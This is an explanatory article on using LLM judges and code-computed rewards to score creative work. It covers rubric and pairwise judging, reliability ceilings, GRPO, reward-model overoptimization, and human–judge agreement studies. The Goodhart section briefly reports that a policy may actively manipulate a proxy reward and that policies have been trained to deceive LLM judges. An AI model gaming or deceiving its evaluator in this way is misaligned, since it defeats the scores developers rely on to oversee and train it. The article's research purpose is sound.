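# LLM judges and programmatic rewards for scoring creative work

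## What is a creativity score, and what changes when it becomes a target?

A creativity score is a number that represents how creative a piece of work is, such as a story, a game, a poster or a research idea. It can come from human raters, but developers of AI systems now often get it from an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that they prompt to score or compare pieces of work, or from code that measures some property of the work. Developers may report the score as a result, or they may use it as a reward, which they try to increase through training or search. A score that works well enough for reporting results can fail as a reward.

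### What researchers mean by "creative"

Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is new and valuable in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the reason for requiring value to Kant, who observed that there can be "original nonsense". A random string of letters, for example, may be new, but nobody praises it as creative. Some accounts also require surprise. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden explains why she asks for ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable".

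Anyone who wants a single number also has to decide how to combine the conditions. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) multiplies them: creativity = novelty × utility × surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To justify multiplying, he gives the examples of a wheel reinvented in the 21st century, which is useful but not novel, and an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless. Multiplying gives both a score of zero, while adding gives both a high score. However, the product doesn't show how much of each quality a work has. Novelty 0.5, utility 1 and surprise 0.5 give 0.25, as do novelty 1, utility 0.5 and surprise 0.5. The mix that suits one field also may not suit another. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026), which expresses Boden's three criteria mathematically,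 lets their relative importance vary by domain.

Whether an idea is new also depends on what it is compared with. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, which makes it psychologically creative, but it isn't historically creative because Shakespeare wrote it four centuries ago. Similarly, *Creative Priming* (2026) measures the originality of a model's response as its distance from a reference set of other responses, so the same text can become more or less original if the set changes.

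Because of the value condition, creative work has no answer key. Code can compare a sum with its correct result, but Boden argues that aesthetic values are hard to recognise and harder to put into words; they change with fashion, differ between cultures and divide people within one culture. Her example is programs that evolve images by random variation. The variation was easy to program, but a person had to pick the survivors in each generation because nobody could state the criteria clearly enough for the program to apply them. A program that evolved ways to locate leaks in oil pipelines did not have this problem. Philosophers also disagree about whether value belongs in the definition of creativity. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device can be creative even if it fails at its purpose and benefits no one, including its maker.

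An LLM judge is an attempt to replace the person who picked the images, but judging creative work is still difficult. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey the rewards that developers use to train language models and find that nearly all of them need either a checkable answer or a preference between two outputs. They note that creative work lacks a clean signal and that human annotators disagree about it substantially.

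### Ways of asking a language model

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one work at a time on a scale. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instructs the model to act as an expert evaluator, look for listed qualities, and reason step by step before giving a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two works and chooses the better one, so it doesn't have to decide what each score on a scale means.

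A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common form, in which each criterion gets a yes or a no and each task can have its own list. Other rubrics offer several described score levels per criterion. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compares that format to a multiple-choice test, in which models favour options at particular positions. Rubrics can also be used with either of the older formats. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) uses the same kind of criterion structure to score one work from 1 to 5 and to choose between two.

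The developer still has to combine the verdicts into one number, and Simonton's aeroplane example applies again here. If the developer adds up the ticks, a story that makes no sense can still earn most of the points for originality and style. A gate prevents this. It is a condition that multiplies the whole reward by zero when the work does not meet it.

### Signals that code computes

A programmatic signal is a value that code computes from a work, or from running it, without having a model judge it. One example is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-word sequences that do not occur in a reference collection of texts.

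An executable check is a programmatic signal from running the work, such as whether a generated game starts. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) uses a more demanding check. The model proposes a research idea and a change to the code of an existing baseline, and the idea passes only if the changed code runs and beats the baseline. Running the code therefore tests part of the value condition, which isn't possible for a short story.

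A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. N-gram novelty becomes one when a developer trains a model to increase it in the hope of more creative prose. It is an imperfect proxy. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), n-gram novelty was positively correlated with expert writers' judgements of creativity, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. The game-generating system CreativeGame combines several programmatic signals into its proxy reward. An LLM judge's score is also a proxy, for readers' opinions. So is the output of a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which one they would prefer.

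### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a method scores the same work. Validity is how well a score measures the quality its users want to measure. A word counter is perfectly reliable because it gives a story the same number every time, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of creativity. An unreliable score cannot be highly valid, because scores that vary widely at random cannot closely track any quality.

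*Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of surprise in text from language models, samples its judge repeatedly on each passage to test reliability and takes the median score. To test validity, it compares the judge's scores with those of human readers. It also compares them with scores from a judge in a second model family, but agreement between the two judges is harder to classify as evidence of reliability or validity, because they may share a taste that readers do not. The study claims to measure only one ingredient of creativity.

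Comparisons with human readers usually come as one of these statistics:

- Spearman's rho measures how closely two rankings of the same works match, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, by the distance between each work's two ranks.
- Kendall's tau takes every pair of works and subtracts the share that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order alike.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the work that people preferred, so that guessing earns about 50%.

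Suppose readers rank four stories A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D. Rho is 0.8. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is 0.67 and pairwise accuracy is 83%. All three numbers describe the same two rankings, so a reader who compares studies has to check which one each study reports and how it treats ties. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* counts ties and invalid outputs as errors in its pairwise accuracy, and gives a separate figure for valid decisions alone, which can only be equal or higher.

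### Three uses of one score

When a developer reports a score, the works already exist, so the score does not change them. Averaging over several hundred works largely cancels the judge's random errors but leaves any steady bias the same size.

Best-of-n selection generates n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, but the judge's errors no longer cancel out, because an output that the judge overrates is more likely to be kept.

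Training changes the model (called the policy) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. After enough steps, the model can produce kinds of text that it almost never wrote before training, and nobody has checked whether the judge scores such text accurately.

Yang and colleagues name two methods that dominate such training, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, the policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, the judge or the code scores each one, and each output receives an advantage:

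advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the wording of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and that of outputs with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the change per update. Four stories with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four stories with scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 have the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the judge, therefore affects the policy as strongly as a difference of a full point. This makes an unreliable judge more damaging in training than in a table of averages.

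The opposite problem is a group in which every story gets a 7. No output scores above the mean, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use judges that give whole numbers from 0 to 9. They get finer distinctions by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 yields 7.4. They mostly use pointwise judging because pairwise judging requires far more judgements in GRPO. For their groups of eight outputs, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, while scoring each output takes eight.

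### Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures in language models the effect described by the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and earlier versions of the idea to Donald Campbell (1969) and the economist Charles Goodhart (1975).

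Tracking the true quality of outputs through a whole optimisation run is expensive because it takes a great many human judgements. The three OpenAI researchers therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

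At first the two rose together. Then the gold score flattened and turned down while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance that optimisation has moved the outputs from those of the original model (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), α is the initial rate of gain, and β is the rate at which the proxy's faults reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by the formula the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

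Part of the shortfall comes from selecting for noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. This noise slows the gain in true quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also described the possibility that a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Liu and colleagues have since trained policies whose outputs deceive LLM judges.

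Larger proxies and more preference data raised the gold score and reduced its decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000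 multiplies that square root by about 1.4. They have yet to test the rule with human preferences or policy training.

In all of these experiments, researchers can check a stand-in for the truth at every step, so they can see when its score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues also point out that their gold model doesn't capture the gap between the labels people give and what people want. A developer who trains a model to write better stories has no gold model. The proxy score in the training log keeps rising after the stories' quality peaks, so the developer can find the peak only by repeatedly asking readers to judge the stories.

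## Whose judgement should a creativity score match?

A researcher can only call an LLM judge's score wrong by comparing it with a human judgement, and people disagree about creative work. Some of this disagreement is random, but some is between groups of readers. In one study of very short stories, raters with creative-writing experience preferred stories by people, while raters without it preferred stories by language models. A judge that agreed with one group would disagree with the other, so whether it appears to work can depend on which raters it is compared with.

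### Agreement among experts

Creativity researchers most often use the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Several people who know a field rate a set of works, such as collages or poems, without conferring. They use their own sense of what is creative and compare the works with one another rather than with great art. The researcher checks how closely the ratings agree. Amabile found that experts generally agreed well under these conditions.

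Raters using this method never have to state their criteria, which avoids the problem Boden described, that people find aesthetic values hard to put into words. But their agreement only shows that they share a standard. A different group might agree equally well on a different one, so the scores depend heavily on who counts as an appropriate observer. Researchers still dispute how much expertise a rater needs. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) reviews the literature and reports that most of the evidence favours experts or "quasi-experts", who have some relevant background, over novices.

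### Sixty models and sixty people

Ismayilzada and colleagues then had three kinds of rater judge the same stories. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and removed one for not following the instructions. They also prompted 60 language models, all from before 2025, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

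Each writer received three cue words and had to use them in a creative story of at most five sentences. Two of the four word sets contained related words (stamp, letter, send; petrol, diesel, pump) and two contained unrelated ones (gloom, payment, exist; organ, empire, comply). The instructions also ruled out the obvious plot, such as stamping a letter and sending it. The researchers discarded stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, which left 431.

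The researchers first measured the stories with code. Several of the measures use semantic distance, which is how far apart two texts lie after a model has converted them into vectors. The measures were:

- lexical diversity, the share of a story's n-grams that are distinct;
- semantic diversity, the average semantic distance between a story and all the others written from the same cue words;
- novelty, how far the average distance between a story's main words departs from the average for the whole collection;
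- surprise, how much the semantic distances change from one sentence to the next;
- complexity, which includes the number of different words and the depth of the sentence structure.

People's stories scored higher than the models' on diversity, novelty and surprise. The models' stories were longer and more complex, and they repeated one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the people's stories.

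The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience. They rated all 431 stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. Another 96 people without such experience did the same for 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 were the LLM judges and rated all 431. The table gives the mean creativity ratings out of 5 and the share of correct guesses about authorship.

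| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points. The non-experts preferred the models' stories by about as much, and the LLM judges preferred them by more. In one human story that the experts rated highly, the narrator meets Vin Diesel at the gym and asks whether he has any siblings named after petrol. The model story they liked best for the same words describes a rusted pump in a field of sunflowers, with a robin nesting in the nozzle.

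The LLM judges also agreed with one another more than the human raters did. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give each work similar scores and the works differ. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts across the four qualities and the guesses about authorship. For the LLM judges' quality ratings, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. A developer who checked only whether the LLM judges agreed with one another would have concluded that they were excellent, even though their preference was the opposite of the experts'.

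The researchers tested how well the computed measures predicted the ratings. The experts' ratings rose with most of the measures of creativity, mainly semantic diversity, which had a coefficient of 0.56. Surprise and lexical diversity had coefficients of 0.09 each, and novelty had no significant effect. For non-experts and LLM judges, the strongest positive predictor was the number of different words in the story, while semantic diversity and novelty predicted lower ratings. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complexity can make a story seem more creative than it is to an untrained reader.

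That explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't establish it. The regression pools stories by people and models, with no term for which of them wrote each story. Since the models' stories were both wordier and more alike, any rater who preferred them for some other reason would seem to reward long vocabulary and punish diversity. The non-experts' comments also complicate the explanation. As a group they had rated the AI stories as more creative, but when the researchers asked how they had identified those stories, they described them as verbose and formulaic, with "lots of pointless adjectives", and described the human stories as more enjoyable.

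Each expert also read all 431 stories, while the non-experts read about 14 each on average. Someone who has read dozens of stories about magical stamps will probably find the next one less original than someone reading their first, so part of the gap between the groups may come from exposure to the collection rather than from expertise. Exposure matters for LLM judges too, because a judge that scores each story separately cannot detect that a model keeps writing the same one.

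The experts may have marked the AI stories down because they recognised them, but recognition alone doesn't explain the result. Although the researchers did not tell the experts who had written each story, the experts guessed correctly 94% of the time. The non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories.

The study used two experts, neither of them a professional writer. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that two is the recommended minimum and that earlier research found quasi-experts about as reliable as experts. The models tested are a larger limitation for anyone applying the result now, because the study doesn't show whether the same experts would still prefer amateurs' stories to a 2026 model's.

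### What ordinary readers prefer

A developer could reasonably decide that most stories are for ordinary readers and that a score should match their opinion. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested such readers in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults in the main experiment each read one of six short stories. People had written three of them and ChatGPT the other three, each matched in theme to a human one. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that the author was a person or an AI system.

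Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. These gaps are much smaller than the one between the non-experts' ratings in the cue-word study, and they concern quality and engagement, which overlap with creativity but are not the same thing. With 1,682 readers, the average rating of each story is fairly precise, but three stories can't represent human fiction, and a different three might have reversed the result.

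Weisberg suggested that readers preferred the ChatGPT stories because they were easier to read and understand. That can't be the whole explanation for non-experts' preferences, because non-experts in the cue-word study preferred the models' stories even though these were more complex than the ones people wrote.

Other readers have shown no such preference. Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler collected stories from ChatGPT and from 100 students, then randomly assigned 380 people to read one or the other kind. The two groups did not differ in how novel or entertaining they found the stories, but those who read AI stories were less transported into them. Because this study used 200 stories, its result depends less on a few particular texts. Together, the studies don't support a general claim that ordinary readers prefer AI fiction. The result seems to vary with the stories and the question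 researchers ask about them.

Readers' ratings also depend on who they believe wrote the work. In *Bot or not*, people rated a story higher when told that a human had written it, whether or not this was true. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower when they thought a machine had written them. The effect persisted across different styles and kinds of character. If the readers in a validation study know which works came from a model, their ratings partly reflect their attitude to AI, and an LLM judge that sees only the text will appear less accurate than it is.

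Leaving out the label doesn't stop readers from guessing who or what wrote a story, although they may guess badly. Sears and Weisberg gave 905 other adults a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which was which. According to Infobae, they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, where chance would give 50%. Readers who reported more expertise with AI did better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not.

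A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize raised the same question about experts. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports readers online alleged that three of the five winning entries were AI-generated, and that a detection tool supported the allegations but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. The allegations are unproven, and even proof would not show that the prize judges were wrong about the quality of the text, since authorship and quality are separate questions.

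Researchers test LLM judges against different human standards. LitBench, a benchmark for judges of creative writing, uses Reddit votes as its labels, while Tutone and colleagues use human ratings. The same judge can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

### How noisy ratings limit agreement

Even well-chosen readers give ratings that contain some random error. A reader may be tired, or may use the scale differently after lunch. This error limits how well any judge can appear to perform, an effect psychologists call attenuation.

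Suppose that each human rating H is the sum of a true score T, which is what the chosen group would say on average, and an independent random error E. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(H)

Now suppose that a perfect judge outputs T exactly. Its covariance with the human ratings is var(T), because the errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives its correlation with the ratings:

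correlation = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(H)) = sd(T) / sd(H) = √reliability

If the reliability is 0.5, half of the variance is error and the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with such ratings is doing much better than it appears, because it has reached about 85% of the ceiling. A judge that correlates at 0.2 has reached only 28%. The ceiling is derived for Pearson correlation, but noise lowers rank correlations similarly. Noise also limits pairwise accuracy. If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, a judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen reader only 70% of the time.

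Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the mean of five such raters has a reliability of 0.83 by the standard formula, and the ceiling rises to 0.91. Two studies can therefore report different correlations for an equally good judge because one used more raters. In the cue-word study, if the intraclass correlations describe the combined ratings, the ceiling would be 0.66 to 0.84 for the non-experts and 0.79 to 0.95 for the experts, depending on which quality they rated.

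The judge's own random error lowers the correlation further. The ceiling on the expected correlation then becomes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.63 for a judge with a reliability of 0.8 and human ratings with a reliability of 0.5. Noise in the human ratings explains the drop from 1 to 0.71, but the further drop to 0.63 comes from the judge's error and should count against the judge.

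Random error in the ratings doesn't excuse a judge that prefers the wrong works. It pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't turn a positive one negative, except by chance in a small sample. It also largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of stories. In the cue-word study, the experts preferred people's stories by 1.25 points and the LLM judges preferred models' stories by 1.85, a reversal too large for random error to plausibly explain.

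A correlation close to the ceiling can be misleading too. Reliability estimates treat everything the raters share as part of the true score, including their biases. If non-experts all overrate wordy stories, a judge that does the same will agree closely with them, and a model trained on its scores can get higher scores by adding words.

The formula also treats differences in taste as error. If half of the readers love a story full of puns and the other half hate it, their ratings have low reliability, but nobody has made a mistake. Recruiting more readers gives a more precise average, but that average is a lukewarm opinion that none of them holds. A judge that predicted that average perfectly would be no use to a developer writing for readers who like puns.

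## Do LLM judges agree with human readers about creative work?

LLM judges agree with human readers more often than chance, but by how much depends on the works. They do best at choosing between two human-written stories when one is clearly more popular than the other. They do worse at comparing stories written by language models, sometimes no better than guessing, and developers need a judge to make these comparisons when they train a model.

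### A judge that gave almost everything a 5

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an LLM judge with human readers on 200 short stories. Half came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from ideas that others post. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each wrote 20 of the remaining stories, using different prompts from the same forum. The readers and the judge rated overall creativity and ten related qualities from 1 to 5, without labels showing who or what had written each story.

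The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in December 2024. It scored each quality in a separate call, so that its score for a story's fluency could not affect its score for originality. The 115 readers ranged from professors to people outside academia and gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The readers could read each story in English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers.

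The table gives the mean scores for six of the eleven qualities. Elaboration means richness of detail.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, LLM stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, LLM stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
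| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The readers found the two sets of stories about equally creative. They rated the LLM stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity. The LLM judge rated the LLM stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every LLM story a 5 on six of those qualities, including creativity.

The creativity scores alone are poor evidence of bias, though. The gap between the two sets is 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. Only the judge's gap is statistically significant, largely because its scores hardly vary. The judge also has no room to show a strong preference, since it already gives human stories 4.90. The bias is clearer on novelty, where the judge's gap is 0.70 and the readers' is 0.15.

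For training, the lack of variation is a bigger problem than the bias. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − R)(N − J))

N is the number of pairs of stories, C is the number that readers and the judge put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. R is the number of pairs that readers tie, and J is the number that the judge ties. If the judge gives every story a 5, it ties every pair, so C, D and N − J are all zero and tau-b is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A developer who used these scores to find the most creative LLM story would have to pick at random, even though readers rated some stories higher than others.

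The human stories received slightly more varied scores, so the researchers could calculate tau for them. Tau was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise, and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven. Even the creativity figure depends on a minority of the scores, because whole-number scores with a maximum of 5 can average 4.90 only if at least nine in ten of them are 5s.

The design probably makes the judge look somewhat worse than it is. The judge's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect", and most competent stories contain clear evidence of some creativity. A prompt that reserved 5 for exceptional work might have spread the scores out. The readers' ratings were also noisy. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about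 0.7. But that much noise doesn't explain a correlation of 0.01 for surprise. The computed measures the researchers tested did no better than the judge.

### Reddit votes as the standard

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with stories from the same forum. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and a judge is right when it picks the one with more upvotes.

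Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won in only half.

Of the ten off-the-shelf judges tested on these pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate at 73%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 70% or 71%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. All ten date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well a 2026 model would do.

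The researchers also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the forum. One type gives each story a score r, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser)

The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the winner is better, so the loss is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser. A model of this type with 8 billion parameters reached 78% accuracy. A second type, which reads both stories and answers "A" or "B", did equally well. Training it to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

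The filters mattered more than the amount of data. When the researchers trained a small reward model on a larger set without the rule about posting times, its accuracy stopped rising at about 65%. Without balancing for length, the model reached about 70% but chose the longer story in most pairs.

Upvotes measure popularity among users of one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation can affect upvotes. When they read 50 pairs of stories, they found that the winners often had a twist or a joke. Three of the six judge prompts they tried asked which story would get more upvotes. A judge could do well on that question by predicting Reddit users' tastes, without being good at recognising creativity.

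### How 70% accuracy fits with a weak correlation

Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from their units, since one reports accuracy and the other reports tau. If there are no ties, an accuracy of 70% is the same as a tau of 0.40 (70% minus 30%), and a tau of 0.23 is the same as an accuracy of 61.5%.

The choice of pairs can account for much of the remaining gap. Suppose that the judge's scores and the readers' scores follow a normal distribution, with a tau of 0.23 between them. If the judge compares every possible pair, it picks the readers' favourite 61.5% of the time. If the same judge compares only the third of pairs whose reader scores differ most, its accuracy rises to just over 70%. LitBench's 25% rule is a different filter, but it also removes pairs that readers rated similarly.

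The other differences also favour LitBench's judges. Both stories in a LitBench pair answer the same prompt, while every story in the other study had its own prompt, so its judge had to compare stories as different as a ghost story and a space adventure. LitBench made judges choose between the two stories, so they could not call both perfect. At least ten people voted on each LitBench story, while about two rated each story in the other study. LitBench's best judge was also a stronger model than Llama 3.3.

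Developers can't infer from either figure how accurate a judge will be in training, because there it has to distinguish between one model's responses to the same prompt, which are often close in quality.

### Choosing between stories by language models

LitBench's follow-up study used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and its best reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six people in the US and UK then compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 readers per pair. They preferred the story the model had rated best 56.4% of the time.

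This is a small margin for the best and worst of 64. An earlier version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a split of 57% to 41% and says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, performed at chance. The readers may account for some of the shortfall, because no judge could have scored much higher if they were nearly evenly divided on most of the pairs. But the reward model also scored poorly on five other benchmarks that consist largely of LLM text, with between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

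*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of texts, all written by language models. The texts are in English and Chinese and include fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising copy. Professional annotators with eight hours of training scored them from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic and 3 meant creative. A pair went into the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point. The researchers also removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, and pairs of very unequal length.

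Fourteen off-the-shelf judges, including reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, averaged 53.9%. The paper calls this statistically indistinguishable from chance. That is doubtful with 1,800 pairs, but a judge with that score would still be of little practical use. The best judge reached 68.7% in English. Annotators saw a clear gap between the two pieces in each pair, so close calls don't explain the low average.

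One reward model did better on the benchmark. It has only 7 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before choosing, and it reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper attributes this to the reasoning. But reasoning can't explain the result alone, because two other models from the same series also reason first and scored only 50% to 63%, and reasoning made LitBench's reward model worse.

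*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports the most favourable result for LLM judges. On 100 hand-labelled samples, its judge agreed with the combined human labels 89.9% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The judge agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with one another on the quality measures, and slightly more on the diversity measures. The result suggests that a judge given narrower questions can come close to human consistency. However, a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge can rank stories, because two raters who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree.

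### Persian texts, advertising and practical ideas

Judges also assess some qualities better than others. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 short literary texts in Persian. People wrote half the texts, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, wrote the rest. Many are a single sentence, such as one that translates as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five native speakers rated each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities.

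The next table shows the average Spearman correlation between the seven judges and the readers. The ceiling is the limit that noise in the readers' average ratings places on this correlation (the square root of the ratings' reliability).

| Quality | Human texts | GPT-3.5 texts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
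| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

For originality, the judges' correlation with readers was 0.40, which is better than it sounds because it is almost two thirds of the ceiling. For attractiveness, they reached only about a ninth of the ceiling. Readers were equally consistent about both qualities, so noise in their ratings can't explain why the judges did so much worse on attractiveness. On overall creativity, the judges agreed with readers less about the model's texts than about people's, which matches the results for English stories.

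More elaborate judging didn't consistently help. Modarres and colleagues tried adding examples with human scores, taking a majority vote of three models, and letting three models debate. The correlations for overall creativity were between 0.31 and 0.42, and those for attractiveness never rose above 0.18. The study names a leading judge for four of the six qualities in human texts: DeepSeek-V3 for originality, Llama 4 for creativity, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for fluency and elaboration. GPT-5, the newest judge, didn't lead on any of the four.

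Emotion may be easier to judge in longer works. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a study of psychological depth in stories. In that study, the correlation between models and people averaged 0.51 and was highest for empathy, at 0.68.

The same survey concludes that LLM judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree with people only moderately to weakly on individual stories. Averaging over many stories explains the difference because it cancels out some of the judge's errors, but it only helps if the systems differ by more than the errors that remain.

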